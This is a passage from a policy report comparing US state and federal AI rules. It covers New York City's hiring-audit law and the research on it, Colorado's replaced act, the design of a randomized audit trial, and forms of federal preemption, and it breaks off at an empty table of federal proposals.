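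A legislature can improve a disclosure rule's chances of surviving a legal challenge by testing the label's wording before requiring it. If a label makes people disbelieve true statements, a challenger can argue that the label itself misleads. A state with test results can answer that argument with evidence.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling will guide federal courts in nine states, including five of the twelve with companion-chatbot laws: California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. A federal disclosure rule would face the same problem, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. If a court struck down the federal rule but left in place the clause that displaced the state rules, companies would have no duty to disclose.

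## Algorithmic discrimination audits

Rules on algorithmic discrimination concern how software treats people, as well as what companies tell them about it. Comparing jurisdictions can show whether such rules work, which is rarely possible for rules on frontier models. New York City has enforced an audit law since July 2023 but has learned almost nothing about discrimination from it. Other legislatures can avoid most of the problems that caused this.

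### How New York City's law works

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, label or recommendation, if the result will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces, that phrase applies only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Suppose two employers use the same software and combine its score with an interview. If one gives the score 40% of the weight and the other gives it 60%, only the second needs an audit.

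The job must also be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied for a particular job.

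The employer then needs an audit no more than a year old. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. The auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors. An audit normally uses records of real applicants. A vendor can pool several employers' records into one audit, and an employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data. The city sets no standards for producing that data.

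An audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 400 men and 300 women apply for a job and the software advances 120 men and 66 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is about 0.73.

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
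| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.73 |

Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer broke the law. The number of applicants matters too. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap as wide as the one in the table would arise by chance only about one time in 50. If 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women advanced, the ratio would be 0.78, but a gap that wide would arise by chance about half the time.

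The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for each combination of sex and race. The worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York* has 23 ratios for one tool. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must report how many applicants did not give their sex or race.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires the employer to post the audit results on the jobs section of its website, with the numbers behind each ratio, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The employer also doesn't have to notify a New Jersey resident who applies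 for a job in Manhattan. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.73 and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The city was counting on publicity to make applicants avoid biased tools and employers look for fairer ones.

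### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then settled on comparing their scoring rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this measure tests only one cut-off, the median score, whereas an employer may choose only from applicants with much higher scores. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers and 28 of them are men, 14% of the men and 6% of the women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.43, but the ratio in the published audit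 is still 1.00.

To see whether this happens in practice, Filippi and colleagues obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used 50 out of 100 as its pass mark. They checked each of the company's ten models for disparities by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of the 20, the city's measure showed no problem for a group whose ratio at the real pass mark was below 0.8. In a fourth, the city's measure flagged a group that the ratio at the real pass mark did not.

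This evidence is weaker than the argument behind it. In one of the three cases the two ratios were 0.80 and 0.79, and in another the city's measure had already flagged a different group. The errors would probably be larger for an employer that interviews only the top few percent than for one with a pass mark in the middle of the scale. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits under the law, but their main point is arithmetic. Auditors could fix the problem by also reporting the ratio at the employer's real cut-off.

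### What the audits have shown

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). The search and a follow-up survey found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

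Those numbers suggest that most employers ignored the law, and the common description of compliance as low is probably right, but nobody can be sure. An employer that posted nothing may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the narrow definition, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

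*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists who worked with the law. Some said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition. They also described poor data. The vendor often holds the records and may not want to hand them over. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows that made a client look good. Another had a client that lacked data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, although the city forbids audits that use guessed data.

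Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled the fullest collection of audit reports in *Auditing the Audits*. They searched for more than a year and had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some software vendors. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, though the law requires a new audit every year.

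Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are consistent because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios, and an audit with 23 ratios has 23 chances to include a low one.

Published audits probably make the software look fairer than it is. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have an incentive to hide a bad audit, because hiding it risks a modest fine while publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination.

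The published ratios are also uncertain because applicants often don't state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose another 100 people had applied for the job in the example without stating their sex, and all were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 66 out of 400, or 16.5%, and their ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.55. If all 100 advanced, the rate would be 166 out of 400, or 41.5%, and women would be the favoured group.

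Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. In the extreme case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could be. Test data was a rarer problem, but at least one auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

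### What the State Comptroller found

The city agency missed most of these faults. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published their report in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 line, and 75% of them never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer.

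The 17 are problems rather than companies, so they don't give a rate of violations. The 32 companies were also an unusual group. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out audits under the law, explain that the companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore left out the larger number of employers that had posted nothing.

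The agency agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and to part of another. It promised to route complaints properly and to ask the city's technology office for help with reviews. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a way to look for violations that nobody has complained about. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread violations. An agency that waits for complaints will rarely find such evidence, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

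Researchers counted documents, interviewed auditors and recalculated ratios, but none of these studies measured discrimination itself or compared who got hired with the law and without it. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. That study will miss people the audit law was supposed to protect if it leaves out applicants whom the software rejected.

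The city's experience did offer other legislatures many lessons in drafting. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to file every audit with the agency in a standard machine-readable format and keep old audits available. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), published by an audit firm, lists problems with the law's data and metrics so that other cities and states can use the findings. A second city that copied the law unchanged would run into the same problems.

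### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act was much broader, covering AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and most users would have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The act would have required action, which New York City's measurement requirement did not, but it did not settle on one measurement.

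Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that the legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, but businesses kept objecting to its risk management duties and impact assessments. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 47 days before the old act would have taken effect.

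Unless the lawsuit delays it, the new law will apply from January 1, 2027, to automated tools that "materially influence" decisions of the same kind, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a shift from broad governance duties to notice, record-keeping and human review. Companies will have to tell people that they use such a tool, explain unfavorable decisions and give people a way to have a person review those decisions.

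The replacement also addresses liability for discriminatory software. As introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) gave individuals no new right to sue but set out how to divide fault between developers and users in cases under existing discrimination law. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the law voids contract clauses that protect a company from the cost of its own discrimination, so a software vendor can't use one to shift that cost to an employer.

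Other legislatures learned from the 2024 act how broad a law one state could sustain, and that passing a law before settling its definitions invites years of delay. Because the act's duties never applied to anyone, legislatures could not learn what an impact assessment costs, and nobody can now check the Common Sense Institute's forecast of job losses.

The attorney general could make the new law more informative by collecting a few simple counts from its first day. Suppose companies reviewed 1,000 automated rejections in a year. If reviewers reversed only two, the human review would probably be a formality, or the software would be making very few mistakes. If they reversed 200, the review would be having a substantial effect. Comparing reversal rates by sex and race would show whether reviewers found more mistakes about some groups than others.

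### Liability for effect or for intent

Other states have mostly relied on liability instead of audits, and they disagree about whether an unequal effect is enough to make an employer liable.

| Place | What the rule targets | Audit | Other duties on private employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Use of a covered tool without an audit or notice | Every year | Publish results, notify applicants |
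| Colorado, from 2027 | Decisions without notice, explanation or human review | No | Keep records |
| Illinois | Use of AI with a discriminatory effect | No | Notify workers and applicants |
| California | Discriminatory effect or intent, under general employment law | No, but testing counts as evidence | Keep data for four years |
| New Jersey | Discriminatory effect or intent, under general law | No | None specific to AI |
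| Texas | Intent to discriminate | No | None specific to AI |

Illinois put its ban on discriminatory use of AI into its Human Rights Act (Cunningham and Witt, Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An Illinois employer whose software advanced women at 73% of the rate for men could face a claim even if nobody intended that result. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, an unequal effect does not by itself prove intent.

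California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations that took effect in October 2025. They do not require audits, but a court or agency may consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the result. This gives employers a reason to test, but they face no yearly deadline and do not have to publish a report. The regulations may encourage honest testing more than New York City's law does, because an employer that finds a problem and fixes it privately improves its legal position.

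Comparing Illinois and Texas could show whether liability for discriminatory effects changes how employers use hiring software. Both states' laws took effect on January 1, 2026, but only the Illinois law imposes that liability. Suppose a delivery company uses the same software to hire warehouse staff near Chicago and near Dallas. If the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose from 0.73 to 0.83 at the Chicago site during 2026 and stayed the same in Dallas, that would be some evidence that the liability has an effect. The comparison is weaker because federal law still allows workers in Texas to sue over unequal effects. A bigger obstacle is that neither state collects the applicant counts needed to make it.

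### Why hiring rules are worth comparing

Hiring suits comparison partly because there are many employers and their applicants are mostly local. Employers also select applicants every day, so researchers need not wait years for data. Civil rights law already defines the protected groups and the idea of an unequal effect, and large employers already report on their workforce to the federal government in standard categories.

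The strongest objection to comparing states is that a few national vendors supply much of the software. The audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection covered tools from 22 vendors. If one of them improves its model to satisfy New York City, applicants in New Jersey benefit too, and a comparison between the two places will show no effect. State comparisons are therefore a poor test of rules about how vendors build software. They work better for rules about how employers use it, because each employer can choose its own cut-off and decide when a person checks the result. Employers can also treat places differently. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs but still used them elsewhere.

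Uncertain definitions that differ between jurisdictions add to employers' legal costs, and officials learn only that the differences confused people. New York City's law applies when a tool will "substantially assist" a decision, and Colorado's applies when it will "materially influence" one. An employer that counts a software score for 40% of its decision is outside the first law but may well be covered by the second, and it has to pay a lawyer to find out.

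Small firms have a good case for an exemption from audits, partly because they have too few applicants to produce reliable results. If software advanced 30% of men and 22% of women, an audit would need about 480 applicants of each sex to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. A firm with 70 applicants a year would pay for an audit that showed very little. A state could exempt employers whose software screens fewer than 1,000 people a year, or let a vendor pool those employers' records. Exempt employers would remain liable under ordinary discrimination law.

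### A trial that would measure the effect

A state could write a trial into its audit law to test whether yearly published audits narrow the gap between men and women in hiring. From the first day, every covered employer would send the state anonymous counts of the men and women who applied for each kind of job, advanced and got an offer. The state would choose half the employers by lottery to start audits in the first year. The rest would start in the third year and serve as the control group until then.

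In the running example, 22% of women advance. Suppose audits would raise that to 25%, which would lift the impact ratio from 0.73 to 0.83 if the men's rate stayed at 30%. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two rates, 0.235, and *d* is the difference between them, 0.03. The result is 16 × 0.235 × 0.765 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,200 women applying to employers with audits and 3,200 applying to employers without. With samples of that size, the state would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it were real.

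The required sample is actually larger because women who apply to the same employer face the same software, cut-off and managers, so their results tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of women per employer and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If each employer had 50 women applicants and *r* were 0.05, the multiplier would be 3.45, and each half of the trial would need about 11,000 women at about 220 employers. With 500 women per employer, each half would still need about 166 employers, so recruiting more employers helps far more than counting more applicants at each one. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and the state could estimate the real value from a few months of counts before the lottery.

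The women's rate might rise only because employers were advancing more people of both sexes, so the trial should also measure the gap between men's and women's rates at each employer. Detecting a three-point change in the gap would take about 6,900 women and 6,900 men in each half of the trial, before any correction for employers. That correction would probably be smaller for the gap than for the women's rate alone, because an employer that is generous to everyone raises both rates.

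A few design choices would decide whether anyone could trust the result:

- Researchers should keep every employer in the half that the lottery gave it, even if the employer stops using the software. Giving up the software is one of the effects of the law.
- The counts should run through to job offers. If the software advances more women but managers then reject them, the law has not helped.
- Employers should report the vendor and version of the software. If a vendor changes its product for all its customers at once, both halves will improve and the trial will understate the benefit.
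- The legislature should decide in advance what would count as failure, for example a gap that had not narrowed by at least two points after two years.

Even a good trial of selection rates would measure discrimination imperfectly, because men and women who apply for a job may differ in experience. An employer could also raise its ratio of women's to men's selection rates by adding points to women's scores, which federal law forbids. Researchers can check for both problems by sending employers pairs of invented applications that are identical apart from the name. If the two names do equally well at employers with audits and unequally at the others, qualifications cannot explain the difference. This method works best for jobs that accept a simple online application, and a university would need the state's permission to run it on this scale.

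The fairness objections seem manageable. Half the employers would have to comply two years before the rest, but legislatures often phase in laws by company size, and a lottery is at least as fair. Applicants to the later employers would go longer without audits, but nobody yet knows whether audits help applicants.

### Which parts should match

The trial needs one state. Comparing several states requires them to record the same things, even where they impose different duties.

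| Part of the rule | Same everywhere or free to differ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the law covers | Same | Different wording costs legal fees and teaches little |
| Groups, including people whose group is unknown | Same | Researchers can't add up categories that don't match |
| Counts of people who applied, advanced and got offers | Same | Anyone can calculate a ratio from the counts |
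| Impact ratio at the employer's real cut-off | Same | The median can hide a gap near the top |
| Vendor, version and dates of use | Same | Researchers can tell when the software changed |
| What an employer must do about a low ratio | Free to differ | States disagree, and nobody knows which duty works |
| Notice, explanation and human review | Free to differ | Each state's companies can apply these locally |
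| Who can sue, and what a published audit proves | Free to differ | Enforcement may matter more than the duty itself |

With a common file, a vendor could prepare one set of figures for every state where its customers hire. This would eliminate most of the cost of duplicate audits, and a small state could join without designing its own form. Legislatures that want more, such as figures on age or disability, could add fields without changing the shared ones. Those additions would be valuable because New York City's audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

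The experiment in the last row of the table would be the cheapest. If fear of lawsuits keeps employers from publishing bad audits, a state could give them limited protection. Plaintiffs could not use a published ratio as evidence for six months while the employer fixed the problem. A neighbouring state with the same audit duty could offer no protection. If many more audits with low ratios appeared in the first state, its legislature would have evidence that fear of lawsuits had kept employers from publishing them. It would also have to check, using the figures in the common file, whether employers used the six months to fix the software.

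## Choosing the legal form: floors, ceilings, equivalence clauses and time limits

After lawmakers decide which parts of a requirement should be uniform and which can vary by state, they have to choose a legal form that produces that result. Suppose Congress required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal office within 72 hours. Depending on how the statute treated existing duties in California, New York and Illinois, a developer might file one report, two or five, and the states might keep all their power to ask for more or lose it.

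### Floors and ceilings

If the federal rule were a floor, the developer would file five reports, one to the federal office and one to each of the four state offices that already require a copy. Every state could still add follow-up questions or widen its list of reportable events. A floor would therefore keep nearly all the learning but remove hardly any duplication.

The public benefit of a federal floor depends on the requirement. Texans already benefit from the safety frameworks that California makes developers publish, so a federal floor would mainly protect them if California repealed its law or a court struck it down. A floor on hiring audits would do much more, because it would cover job applicants in all the states without such a rule.

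Floors can also cause arguments about which rule is stricter. Suppose the federal rule gave developers 72 hours to report incidents but covered only those that injured someone, while a state rule gave them 15 days but covered every break-in to an outside company's systems. Neither rule is stricter overall. If Congress preserved only "stricter" state laws, judges would have to rank the two. Congress would do better to require that developers obey the federal rule, and to preserve any state rule unless obeying both is impossible.

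A ceiling would leave the developer with one report. No other form removes duplicate, stacked and conflicting rules at once, but the states stop learning and a mistake in the federal text applies everywhere until somebody corrects it. How much state law a ceiling blocks also depends heavily on a few words. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the words "rates, routes or services" in the 1978 airline law stopped states from enforcing their guidelines on deceptive fare advertising. But Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025) points out that the law left in place state rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing.

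Congress can also set one standard and let several governments enforce it, as it did for nutrition labels. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, takes this approach. Under the July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, any state attorney general could opt in to receive reports from licensed outside assessors and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per day of violation. The sponsors did not want enforcement to depend on the federal government alone. But a state's suit would stop as soon as the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. A federal official who sued and settled cheaply could probably block the states' suits.

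States impose ceilings too. California and Illinois both bar their cities from regulating the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The reasoning resembles the case for a federal rule: a developer can't train a separate model for San Francisco or Chicago, and a city would learn nothing from requiring another safety framework. Using this argument against cities while rejecting it from Congress is a little awkward for a state, but the two positions are consistent if the state has put a real rule in place and Congress has not.

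Neither ban covers most city rules on how people use AI, which are the ones worth comparing. The moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have covered them. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the moratorium would have applied to cities and counties as well as states, so New York City could not have enforced its hiring audits. Hung (2026) uses Portland, Oregon, which restricts facial recognition, to ask what would happen to a city's choice if federal law blocked local action for ten years.

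### Preemption that expires

Congress can set a ceiling with an end date. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier bill, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (quoted in The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The federal duties would have continued after the bar expired, so the ceiling would have become a floor in the fourth year.

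According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the end date would have forced Congress to stay engaged. The federal ban on new internet access taxes gives some reason to doubt this. Congress passed it in 1998 for three years, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An end date forces a decision only if both sides dislike what happens when the date passes, and industry had no reason to want the tax ban to lapse.

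Bullock, writing in November 2025, thinks even three years may be too long for AI, since ChatGPT had not come out three years earlier. He suggests two years might work for narrow categories of state law.

An expiring ban also imposes uniformity before allowing state trials, the reverse of the order in Callander and Harstad's theory. A three-year ban starting in mid-2027 would block the 2028 and 2029 rounds of the Illinois audit. That would do little harm if the federal law required its own audits and publication of the results, as the June draft would have done. Otherwise, Congress would have no more evidence in 2030 than it has now.

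A temporary ban on state laws would save companies less than they might expect. A preempted statute normally stays on the books, so California's duties would probably revive on the day the ban lapsed, and a sensible developer would keep its compliance paperwork up to date throughout.

### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy a state law by complying with a federal rule that is judged to be as strong. It gives up the state's paperwork without giving up its standard. California's SB 53 has the most detailed version, which covers only incident reporting:

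1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must aim at catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It need not require any report to California.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal route tells the office so.
3. The developer then counts as complying with California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
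4. If it falls short of the federal standard, it has broken California law.
5. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

The fourth step lets California's attorney general enforce a federal rule even if federal officials ignore it. Because guidance documents count, California could also make a voluntary federal standard binding on every developer that chose this route. The first step is the weak point, because if a federal report never reaches California, the state would have the right to sue but little information about when to do so.

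New York avoids that problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy of the federal report. If all three states accepted the federal rule, the developer in the opening example would file once and forward one copy to New York, plus any copies Illinois requested.

Illinois adds the condition that a federal rule can replace the state's only if it requires audits that are as strict. This makes sense, since a federal law with weaker checks could otherwise end the audit that sets Illinois apart. But the condition is harder to apply than it looks, because federal and state law may not cover the same developers. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* summarizes the three tiers of developer in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version required a yearly independent audit of "large" developers, defined as those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development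 spending over 36 months. Illinois uses only a revenue threshold, set at $500 million.

| Invented developer | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Audit under Illinois law | Yearly audit under the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 million | $700 million | Yes | No |
| B | $100 million | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| C | $5 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |

For company C, the federal bill was stricter. The largest developers would have had to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their frameworks were adequate, not just whether they followed them, and to report at least every six months. The government could also have ordered an extra assessment to check an earlier one, a power that Illinois lacks. For company A, the federal bill required no audit. If Illinois judged the bill as a whole, it would have to either exempt A from an audit or make C pay for a second one that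 adds nothing. Judging equivalence developer by developer avoids both results, and Illinois could settle the point with a sentence in its rules.

Federal action may raise the question before Congress passes anything. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. That is a year before Illinois's audit duty starts. The deadline is not a statute, and a later president could drop it, so Illinois would be unwise to treat it as a federal rule. Illinois could still accept the same auditor's work if it met the state's standard.

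Equivalence clauses also fail when nobody acts on them. California's office "may" designate a federal rule but has no deadline for deciding, and three states could each reach a different answer about the same rule. A better clause would require the agency to decide within 90 days after a federal rule takes effect and to publish its reasons, and would let it accept another state's finding.

### Two standards and no more

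The Clean Air Act limits carmakers to two sets of emissions standards, one federal and one set by California. The Environmental Protection Agency must grant California a waiver to set its own standards unless the state was arbitrary in judging them at least as protective as the federal ones, has no compelling need for separate standards, or has given carmakers too little time to comply. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that industry learned it could live with two standards but not with more.

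This form lets one large state experiment and limits the cost of variation among the others. But Congress has to choose that state in advance, and it chose California because it had regulated first, whether or not its rules were the best. The waiver also depends on who holds power in Washington. The first Trump administration withdrew an important one in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress cancelled three in 2025.

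For frontier models, a two-standard rule would work much like a floor. No developer would train two versions of a model, so all of them would follow the stricter standard everywhere. The advantage over a floor would be that only one state's additions could apply, rather than any state's.

Chatbot notices suit the form better because an operator can show different words in different states. Suppose Congress wrote one notice and let states choose a single alternative that requires hourly reminders for everyone. Twenty states might take each version and ten might take neither. Researchers could learn more from two large groups of states than from a dozen laws that each differ in several ways, and operators would need only two designs. Because states would choose their own group, random assignment within a state would still give clearer evidence.

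### Model acts and compacts

States can also agree on a text themselves. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, drafts model acts and asks legislatures to pass them. Its 1999 act on electronic signatures became law in every state except New York, which kept its own statute. In 2000 Congress passed a law on the same subject that let a state displace the main federal rule by adopting the model act as approved. This gave states a reason to adopt the text unchanged, and companies got nearly uniform rules without a federal agency.

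Congress could use the same technique for the common file of hiring data. A federal statute could set a default format that would not apply in any state that adopted the model format. States would still choose their own penalties, notices and rights to sue.

A model act reduces costs less if legislatures edit it, and each can do so at any time. Adoption may also stall among states controlled by one party, because party control now strongly predicts which laws states copy. The three frontier laws are nearly a model act already, but they have no standing drafter to propose a correction to all three legislatures together. That matters now because the definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

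An interstate compact binds its members more tightly because it is a contract between states. The insurance compact, which began operating in 2006, lets a company file a life insurance product once with a joint commission instead of in each member state. California and New York did not join when it began, so insurers still had to file separately in two of the largest markets. Compacts can also conflict with state constitutions. In 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the legislature could not give the commission power to override a Colorado statute. The compact's standard let life insurers refuse to pay for suicides within two years of purchase, while Colorado law let them refuse only within one year.

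Congress could solve the Colorado problem by consenting to the compact, which would then have the force of federal law. But a Congress able to agree on that could probably pass a federal rule. For a shared reporting form, the three state offices need only an agreement among themselves, not a compact. A compact would be worth the trouble if they wanted a joint body that could update the frontier-model threshold in every member state on the same day.

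### What happens without Congress

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. The executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, which led to the Justice Department's task force, also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. It directed the communications and trade regulators to consider whether federal standards could displace state rules.

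A federal agency can displace state law only with a power Congress gave it, and Congress has given no agency a general power over AI safety. Conditions on federal money must also be based on what Congress enacted. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its frontier law the following July, so the threat did not stop either state.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. To win a case, the task force has to show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or violates the Constitution. Conflict with a federal statute is a narrow ground while there is no federal AI statute.

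The first large test came in Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side. The legislature replaced the law before the court ruled on its validity. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for that change, but it set no precedent about how far a state may go.

Critics often suggest that state AI laws burden interstate commerce unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but raise very little of it, so nearly all the burden fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not control commerce outside its borders in this way.

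All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because its practical effects fall mostly in other states. They divided over a 1970 test under which courts strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Three justices thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral views about animals. The other six kept the test in some form, but only four of them thought the producers had alleged a heavy enough burden to continue, so the producers lost by five votes to four.

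After *Ross*, a developer can't defeat SB 53 just by showing that it has to follow California's rule in every state. It would have to show that the law favours Californian companies, which would be difficult because several of the largest developers are based there, or that the law's burden far exceeds its benefits. Publishing a framework and filing an occasional report costs too little to show that. A developer would have a stronger case if two states made conflicting demands about how to train a model. It could then cite the Court's older decisions on trains and lorries, including the one against Arizona's limit on train length, because *Ross* left them standing.

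Courts can therefore strike down a state law that is extreme or compels speech too broadly, but they can't supply a common deadline, form or definition. Without Congress, those depend on the states.

### How the federal proposals sort the four requirements

Over eighteen months, federal proposals moved from displacing almost every state AI law to displacing very few. The House passed the broadest version in May 2025, a ten-year moratorium that would have displaced state rules without setting federal ones. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, tested the moratorium's language against enacted laws in five policy areas, including children's online safety and the transparency of AI developers. Bullock describes how the moratorium's supporters shortened it to five years, exempted laws that apply to all technologies and tied it to broadband funding before the Senate removed it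 by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill, but failed.

The White House sent Congress a short legislative framework in March 2026. It proposed barring states from regulating AI model development, preempting other state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and keeping general laws such as those against fraud. It opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI.

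The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan was the first of these to include a detailed federal replacement. It was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could preempt the three state frontier laws, and Trahan's office said the draft would turn those laws into national standards. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

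In July the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it limited preemption to the functions the bill would perform and barred states from adding new substantive duties on catastrophic risk. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge because it left state power over child safety, privacy and consumer protection intact, according to a release from Trahan's office. Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. By December 4, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills would preempt stronger state laws.

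| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Incident reporting | Safety frameworks | Disclosure | Discrimination audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
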